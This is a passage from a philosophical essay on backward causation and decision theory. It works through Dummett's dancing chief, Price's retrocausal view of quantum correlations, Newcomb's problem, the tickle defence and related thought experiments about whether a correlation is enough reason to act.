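Dummett's experiments seem to avoid this problem, because the observers make their reports before the chief decides whether to dance. But someone still has to discover which reports were false. If people look for bribes only in years when the chief has danced, they will find false reports of cowardice only in those years. The chief might also be readier to dance when a report already seems doubtful. He could let a coin toss decide instead, which would also be sensible because, as Price points out in *The practical arrow*, intervening to produce an act normally breaks its correlation with earlier events.

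The best test would be to toss a coin before every dance and ask an independent witness afterwards how the men had behaved. However, if the witness could have told the chief this before he danced, (iii) would be true and the testers could bilk him. The chief needs a source of information that is reliable after the dance but unavailable before it. Such a source involves no contradiction, so Dummett's concession does not refute him. But in the story, only luck keeps a truthful witness from arriving before the dance. Ben-Yami's objection to Tooley's wall applies here too, since a barrier that merely happens to prevent interference does not change the kind of causation behind it.

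Dummett called the chief's attitude "paradoxical and unnatural". Roache left questions about agency aside in her 2009 paper, but she later argued that agents very much like us could prudently take it, even by our own standards. The earlier figures make this easier to believe. With the less accurate observers, the men were far more likely to have been brave if the chief danced after a bad report than if he did not. If he had good evidence for those figures, and if a correlation is enough reason to act, it would be careless of him not to dance.

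A single correlation of this kind can be very weak evidence, as a real experiment shows. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici published a trial of retroactive prayer in the medical journal *BMJ*. He took the records of 3,393 patients who had had bloodstream infections at an Israeli hospital between 1990 and 1996. In 2000 he divided them at random into two groups, and someone then prayed for one of the groups. In that group 28.1% had died, compared with 30.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients in the prayer group had also had shorter hospital stays (P = 0.01) and shorter fevers (P = 0.04). But even without any prayers, about one in a hundred random divisions of the same records would produce a difference in hospital stays at least as large. To support (i), the difference would have to keep appearing in new trials. The outcomes were also already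 on file, so a tester could have looked up who had died and asked for prayers for those patients alone.

### Could physics prevent anyone from checking first?

The chief needs some fact about the world that prevents anyone from learning about the hunt before he dances. Price thinks quantum mechanics may set a similar limit on what we can learn about particles. He explains the idea in a dialogue with the physicist Travis Norsen, *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021).

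The proposal concerns pairs of particles that fly apart from a common source. An experimenter at each end chooses what to measure, and the results at the two ends are correlated. The physicist John Bell proved that properties the particles already carry cannot explain all of these correlations if two assumptions hold: the properties do not depend on what the experimenters later choose to measure, and no influence travels faster than light. Price gives up the first assumption. He holds that an experimenter's choice affects the properties the particle had before it reached the measuring instrument.

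Price distinguishes this from the idea that something in the distant past controls both the particles and the experimenters' choices. He agrees with critics that such a hidden common cause would undermine experiments in general, because scientists must be able to treat their choice of settings as free. In his proposal, the choices remain free and the particles' properties depend on them.

Bell was not persuaded, and in 1988 he wrote to Price about backward causation: "When I try to think of it I lapse quickly into fatalism." Price answers that this is the old fatalist argument if the worry is only that the particle already has a property matching a choice not yet made. He takes bilking more seriously. If someone could discover the particle's property before it reached the instrument, they could switch to a setting that should have given it a different property.

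But to discover the property, they would have to measure it. Suppose you put a polarising filter in a photon's path to find out how it is polarised before it reaches the main instrument. The filter is now the first instrument the photon meets, so on Price's view the filter's angle affects how the photon was polarised on its way to the filter. The filter can also change the polarisation of the light that passes through it. You therefore haven't found out how the photon would have been polarised without the filter, so you can't use the result to bilk the main instrument. Price calls this possibility "Dummett's loophole". Unlike a wall or a bribed observer, this obstacle would come from the laws that govern the particles.

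More recent versions of the proposal use colliders, events with two separate causes. For example, either smoke or a test button can set off a fire alarm. Smoke and button-pressing are normally unrelated, but they are correlated if you consider only the times when the alarm rang, because if nobody pressed the button, there was probably smoke. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part I* (2026) summarises a proposal by Price and Ken Wharton that the link between the two particles is a correlation of this kind, which appears when conditions are imposed at both the beginning and the end of an experiment. Nobody can use this correlation to send a signal faster than light.

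*Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (2026) applies this to influence on the past. Suppose an earlier event depends on the later choices of two people, Alice and Bob. If the event could have gone either way, both choices influence it. If only one result is possible, Alice's choice influences Bob's instead, because the two choices together must fit that result. The paper suggests that people may dismiss backward causation because they assume the past is constrained in this way. Dummett's visitors reason similarly when they treat the men's cowardice as settled and ask whether the chief can still dance.

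The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to explaining quantum results by backward causation. In one experiment, a detector registers one photon of a pair 8 nanoseconds before its partner, and the first photon's behaviour seems to depend on how the partner is detected later. David Ellerman argues that it is a fallacy to conclude that the later measurement determined an earlier state, because the particle was in a superposition, a combination of possible states, until the measurement and so had no definite earlier state to bring about. This is a good objection to treating the experiment as proof of backward causation, but it is less effective against Price, who proposes that particles do have definite properties beforehand.

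Tim Maudlin objects that a theory with causes in both directions must abandon the picture in which the past generates the future, and that local theories would then no longer be mathematically tractable. According to the encyclopedia, no empirical evidence specifically supports any of these interpretations, and physicists can interpret the same experiments in many other ways.

Even if Price is right about particles, his proposal gives the chief no reason to doubt (iii). A lion hunt leaves wounds, tracks and memories, and people can examine these without changing how the young men behaved.

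An event that left no trace would be a better candidate for backward causation, since nobody could check first whether it had happened. *Backward causation harder than it looks* discusses an account of causation by the philosopher David Albert on which any unrecorded past event is open to backward causation, though nobody could observe it happening. The paper objects that this would make backward causation rampant, because the past must contain countless unrecorded events, such as coconuts falling in long-lost jungles. Such events would be no use to the chief anyway, because if his hunts had left no trace, he could never have discovered that they went better when he danced.

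## Newcomb's problem: is a correlation enough reason to act?

The chief has a reason to dance only if the correlation between dancing and bravery is enough to give him one. In 1964 Dummett assumed that it is. Five years later the American philosopher Robert Nozick published a puzzle invented by the physicist William Newcomb, and philosophers have argued ever since about whether such a correlation is enough reason to act.

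Price (2011) presents the puzzle as a game with God and Satan in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*. God offers you a closed box. You may also take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. Satan has already predicted your choice. He put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. He is right about 99% of the time.

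In evidential decision theory, you weigh each outcome by its probability given the act. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Evidential theorists therefore take one box. They would do so even if Satan were a much worse predictor, because taking one box has the higher expected value once he is right more than 50.05% of the time.

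In causal decision theory, you hold fixed whatever your act cannot influence, which here includes what Satan put in the closed box. If that box is full with probability p, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. Causal theorists therefore take both boxes, whatever p is.

### What the dance costs

Dummett mentions no drawback to dancing, and without one, causal and evidential decision theory do not conflict. A causal decision theorist who is sure that the dance cannot affect the hunt has no reason either to dance or to stop. The chief faces a Newcomb problem only if he would rather not dance.

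Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the men's bravery is worth 100 to him and the last two days of dancing cost him 1:

| | The men were brave | The men were cowards |
|---|---|---|
| He dances | 99 | −1 |
| He rests | 100 | 0 |

Suppose, as before, that the probability of bravery is 0.9 if the chief dances and 0.2 if he does not. For an evidential theorist, dancing is worth 0.9 × 100 − 1 = 89 and resting is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the chief should dance. A causal theorist who thinks the past is fixed uses the same probability p that the men were brave whether or not the chief dances. Dancing is then worth 100p − 1 and resting is worth 100p, so he should rest whatever p is.

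If the dance does cause the bravery, the causal theorist also gets 89 and 20, and tells the chief to dance. The chief doesn't have to be confident of this. Suppose he gives probability c to the dance causing the bravery, and the remaining probability to its making no difference. Dancing then brings an expected gain of 70c, minus 1 for the dance itself, so he should dance if c is more than 1/70, or about 1.4%. After a long run of Dummett's experiments, a causal theorist could hardly put c lower than that without ruling out backward causation on principle.

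Philosophers usually stipulate that there is no backward causation in Newcomb's problem, as Kment does in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. Nobody can stipulate this for the chief, because he and his visitors disagree about whether his dancing can affect the past.

### Dummett takes one box

Dummett discussed Newcomb's problem in "Causal Loops" (1986), from which Price and Liu quote several passages. In one version, a psychologist has put either £10 or £1,000 in each of two boxes, depending on how many he predicted Smith would open. Smith opens both, reasoning that he will get twice as much that way, and gets £20. When Jones calls him a fool, Smith answers that he would have got no more than £10 if he had opened only one. Jones can reply that in that case the psychologist would have put £1,000 in each.

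Dummett thought that Smith's counterfactual arguably fits ordinary usage better. But this does not show that Jones is foolish when he opens one box and collects £1,000. Dummett would have done the same. In a version with prizes of $1,000 and $10,000, he accepted that after taking one box he might have to say that taking both would have brought him $11,000, but he called this "only a remark about our use of counterfactual conditionals". Before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability that taking both would get him only $1,000.

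Dummett found the meaning of counterfactuals obscure, and their purpose even more obscure. A murder verdict may depend on whether the victim would have died anyway, but he thought this showed only that people had given the counterfactual a purpose, not why they should. He was just as impatient with appeals to the word "cause". Someone who wonders whether to act for the sake of a past event is asking "Is there any sense in doing this thing?", and Dummett thought it was a cheat to answer by explaining how people use a word.

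Causal theorists reply that Dummett is ignoring something he knows. The psychologist has already filled the boxes, and Dummett would get more by taking both, whatever is in them. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, supports this with an argument that goes back to Nozick. A friend who had seen inside the closed box and wanted you to do well would tell you to take both, whether it was empty or full. Since you know what she would advise, you can follow her advice without hearing it.

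For the chief, the friend would be a runner who knows how the hunt went. Whether the men were brave or cowardly, the runner would tell him to save his strength and not dance. A chief who has given up belief (iii), that he can know about the hunt independently of whether he intends to dance, will doubt that any runner knows this. But the causal theorist needs only an imaginary runner, and the chief agrees that the men have already been either brave or cowardly.

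The textbook also points out that an evidential theorist would pay £500 not to learn what is in the box. The chief would be in the same position. If he heard a report he trusted completely, he would rest whatever it said, and the men are usually cowards when he rests. On the figures above, he should be willing to give up to 69 to keep a truthful runner out of the village. This is awkward for the evidential theorist, because knowing more about the hunt would not make the men any less brave.

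One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich. The textbook answers with a game that has two buttons, "dark" and "blonde". Players who press the button matching their hair win a thousand if they are dark-haired and a million if they are blonde. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" becomes rich, but dark-haired players never had the chance. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a dark-haired player who pressed "blonde" to get the million would not get it, whereas people who take one box to get the million almost always do.

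### "Click!" at tuppence a time

Price and Liu turn Dummett's 1954 example into a Newcomb problem by charging him tuppence whenever he says "Click!" to keep a bill out of the envelope. He would save tuppence by keeping quiet, whether or not the envelope holds a bill, but they presume he would pay. A causal theorist would object that saying the word does not cause the absence of a bill. Price and Liu ask how the theorist can know this, and argue that either answer leads to trouble.

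One answer is to define causes without mentioning rational action, for instance by insisting that no cause comes after its effect. On this definition "Click!" is at most a "quasi-cause", as Dummett called it in 1954. The causal theorist must then explain why anyone who wants fewer bills should care whether "Click!" is a cause or a quasi-cause. Changing the definition does not seem to help, because Price and Liu think one could always imagine a reliable correlation that did not meet the new definition but still looked worth using.

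The other answer is to build rational action into the definition of a cause, so that A causes B only if it makes sense to do A for the sake of B. Dummett relied on a similar connection in 1964. But then the causal theorist cannot use facts about causes to prove that paying for "Click!" is irrational, because we would have to settle whether "Click!" is worth paying for before we could know whether it is a cause.

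Price and Liu accept the second answer, and support it with a comparison to chance. The American philosopher David Lewis, a leading two-boxer, held that your confidence in an event should normally match what you think its chance is. If you know a coin is fair, you should be 50% confident of heads. But if a trustworthy crystal ball shows the coin landing tails, Lewis thought you should believe the ball, and he treated this as an exception to his rule. Ned Hall preferred to keep the rule and say that crystal balls make the chances strange.

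Lewis and Hall would both bet on tails, so they disagree only about what to call a chance. Price and Liu think Dummett's change of mind was similarly about what to call a cause. In 1954 he allowed exceptions to the rule that people should act for the sake of a result only if the act would cause it. In 1964 he kept the rule and allowed strange causes. Price and Liu know of nobody who would still accept an even bet on heads after seeing tails in the crystal ball. They think two-boxers take the corresponding position about causation.

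A causal theorist can answer that the ball is a different kind of evidence. If it shows tails, the coin will land tails however you bet, so you can use the information without treating your bet as a sign of anything. The correlation in Newcomb's problem is evidence about the box only through your own choice, since the box is probably full if you take it alone and probably empty if you take both.

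The causal theorist can also put the same challenge to evidential theorists. They too define probability without mentioning rational action, so why should we choose an action because it would be good news? Price and Liu would answer that people who follow the correlation end up richer. That answer works only when these people do end up richer, and with some correlations they don't.

### When acting on a correlation destroys it

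Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. The textbook gives smoking a small value and cancer a large cost:

| | No cancer | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 1 | −9 |
| Do not smoke | 0 | −10 |

If the probability of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for everyone else, smoking has an expected value of −7 and not smoking has one of −2. An evidential theorist therefore seems required to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about a gene.

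Evidential theorists reply with the "tickle defence". The gene works by producing a desire, and smokers can notice their own desires. Someone who feels the desire already has evidence that they carry the gene, and smoking adds no further evidence. The probability of cancer is then the same whether they smoke or not, so they may as well smoke.

Price and Liu rely on the causal theorist's argument here. People who stop smoking to avoid cancer have the gene just as often as if they had kept smoking, so they get just as much cancer and less pleasure. Nobody can tell the smokers that the quitters did better. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, both sides agree that one-boxers usually leave with more money.

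Price gives another example in *The practical arrow*, a commentary on the philosopher Jenann Ismael published online in 2025. Suppose that a taste for a certain doughnut is a sign of a Berlin childhood. If you are watching a woman in a bakery and hope that she grew up in Berlin, it makes sense to hope that she picks that doughnut. But it makes no sense for her to pick it in order to have grown up there, even if she has forgotten where she lived, because choosing it for that reason breaks the link between the doughnut and her childhood. Price adds that if you raise a child in Berlin, the child will still tend to want the doughnut later, so the link survives in that direction.

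Price thinks this difference arises because people deliberate before they act. The woman's deliberation comes between her childhood and her choice, so it can interrupt whatever usually connects them. The chief's deliberation likewise comes between the hunt and his last two days of dancing.

Most of the chief's record passes this test, because he danced in order to make the men brave and they usually were. But the comparison with years when nobody danced is doubtful. Suppose a fever sometimes spreads through the tribe, and the men are brave on 90% of hunts in healthy years and 20% in fever years. Suppose also that the chief has danced in every healthy year and no fever year. This would produce the figures above even though the dance does nothing. If he forced himself to dance through the fever, the men would still be brave only 20% of the time.

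An evidential theorist who knew about the fever would not dance either, because resting is worth one more than dancing in both cases, 90 against 89 in a healthy year and 20 against 19 in a fever year. The chief knows whether he is ill, so he has the equivalent of a smoker's tickle.

Letting a coin decide when he dances would help the chief test his observers and would also show whether the fever explains his record. If the correlation then disappears, both theories imply that he should rest. If it remains, the causal theorist can no longer compare him to the quitters, because a chief who dances to make the men brave does get brave men more often.

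### A box that nobody can check in time

Schmidt (1998) begins with Dummett's chief in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation* and tries to replace the magic with physics. You find two open boxes on the kitchen table on your birthday. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but contains a cheque too small to see with any microscope, made out for either £1,000,000 or nothing. You have one minute to take the £1,000 or leave it.

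The predictors are "dwarfs", many orders of magnitude smaller than the particles in your body. Your universe is deterministic, and they can measure those particles so precisely that they know what you will do for the next 24 hours. Exactly 24 hours before your deadline, they filled in the tiny cheque, writing £1,000,000 if they saw that you would leave the £1,000. But they can move your particles only very slightly, so anything they do takes at least 24 hours and one minute to have an effect that you could notice. If they tried to tell you the amount, their message would arrive at least a minute after your deadline.

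The player in Schmidt's story has a better reason than the chief to deny (iii). The chief's observers may be liars, but someone could replace them. In Schmidt's story, the same physical limits that make the predictions reliable keep the player from learning the answer. Unlike in Price's quantum case, somebody does know the answer, but cannot tell the player. The story also leaves the two-boxer's well-informed friend with no way to help. When the player mentions an all-knowing observer who would recommend taking everything, the dwarfs reply that as far as they know there isn't one.

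Schmidt thinks that you should leave the £1,000 and that, for ordinary human purposes, your choice influences what the dwarfs wrote the day before. He imagines robots that kill a dwarf whenever they predict that a player will take the money. He argues that a court would convict a player who knew this and still took the money, and that people used to such cases would come to say that the player caused the death. He admits that a dwarf technician could reasonably describe the same events without backward causation.

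The obvious objection is that the state of your body the day before caused both the prediction and your choice. Schmidt answers that in a deterministic universe some earlier state of the world causes everything, so the objection would rule out all causation. That doesn't follow, because when a ball breaks a window, an earlier state of the world caused the throw, but the ball also travels from the throw to the window. Nothing travels from your choice to the tiny cheque. The dwarfs' advice fits the objection better than it fits Schmidt's view. They recommend leaving the £1,000 if you ask before they have made their prediction, but consider advice futile afterwards.

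Schmidt also had not finished proving that creatures with all the dwarfs' abilities could exist, even under Newton's laws. But he may not need backward causation to justify leaving the £1,000. Kment argues that people should follow evidential theory if they are sure that facts beyond their influence determine what they will do, follow causal theory if they are sure of the opposite, and weigh the two if they are sure of neither.

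Kment relies on a bet devised by Arif Ahmed. You are certain that the past and the laws of nature determine everything you do, and you can raise your arm or keep it down:

| | The past and the laws require you to keep it down | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | $10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

You cannot influence the past or the laws, and raising your arm pays $9 more in either column, so standard causal theorists must tell you to raise it. But you can be certain that you will lose $1 if you raise it and win $1 if you keep it down. Kment agrees with Ahmed that you should keep it down. On this view, Schmidt's player should leave the £1,000, because nobody in a deterministic universe can act differently while the past and the laws stay the same. The view helps the chief only as far as he thinks earlier facts settle whether he will dance. If he is sure they don't, he should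 rest.

### News from the future

Price thinks foreknowledge creates a difficulty for causal theorists. In one case from his 2011 paper, God tosses a fair coin and puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan, who can see the future, tells you that the coin lands tails 99% of the time when people take only the closed box, and heads 99% of the time when they take both. Price thinks you should act on this tip and leave the $1,000. He argues that Lewis, who would trust a crystal ball over the chances, has no good reason to ignore Satan.

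He proposes that event A causally depends on event B if an expert deciding whether to bring about B would treat B as changing the probability of A. By this definition, taking one box makes tails more likely, so causal theorists can take one box too.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that a causal theorist can consistently ignore Satan. They call this "mad-dog" position viable, though not pleasant. Someone who holds it will probably go home with $1,000 and look ridiculous, but that doesn't make them irrational. They compare this person to someone who rejects superstition, walks under a ladder, and immediately falls over and loses their keys down a drain. A superstitious friend will enjoy this, but the fall doesn't show that walking under the ladder was a mistake.

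They also answer Nikk Effingham, who argued in a 2020 book that time travel should make causal theorists choose as evidential theorists do. In one of his cases, you are about to dig for a statue you badly want. Tomorrow's newspaper, brought back from the future, reports that somebody with one thumb found it. Everyone at the dig seems to have two thumbs, and you have a pair of hedge clippers. Effingham thinks you should cut off a thumb, because in such cases finding the statue depends causally on doing so.

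Bourne and Caddick Bourne grant that if the report is true and you keep both thumbs, you will not find the statue. But finding it depends on cutting off a thumb only if you would also find it if you cut one off. Another one-thumbed person might find it instead, since losing a thumb does not make anyone better at digging. If the newspaper had named you as the finder, you could look forward to finding the statue and regret whatever was going to happen to your thumb.

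This is a good objection to Effingham, but their reply to Price is less decisive. The ladder case involves a single piece of bad luck, whereas Satan's tip describes what happens in 99% of cases. If people who walked under ladders fell over 99% of the time, and kept falling that often when a coin toss decided who walked under them, even someone who rejected superstition would start looking for a cause, and the chief claims to have a similar record.
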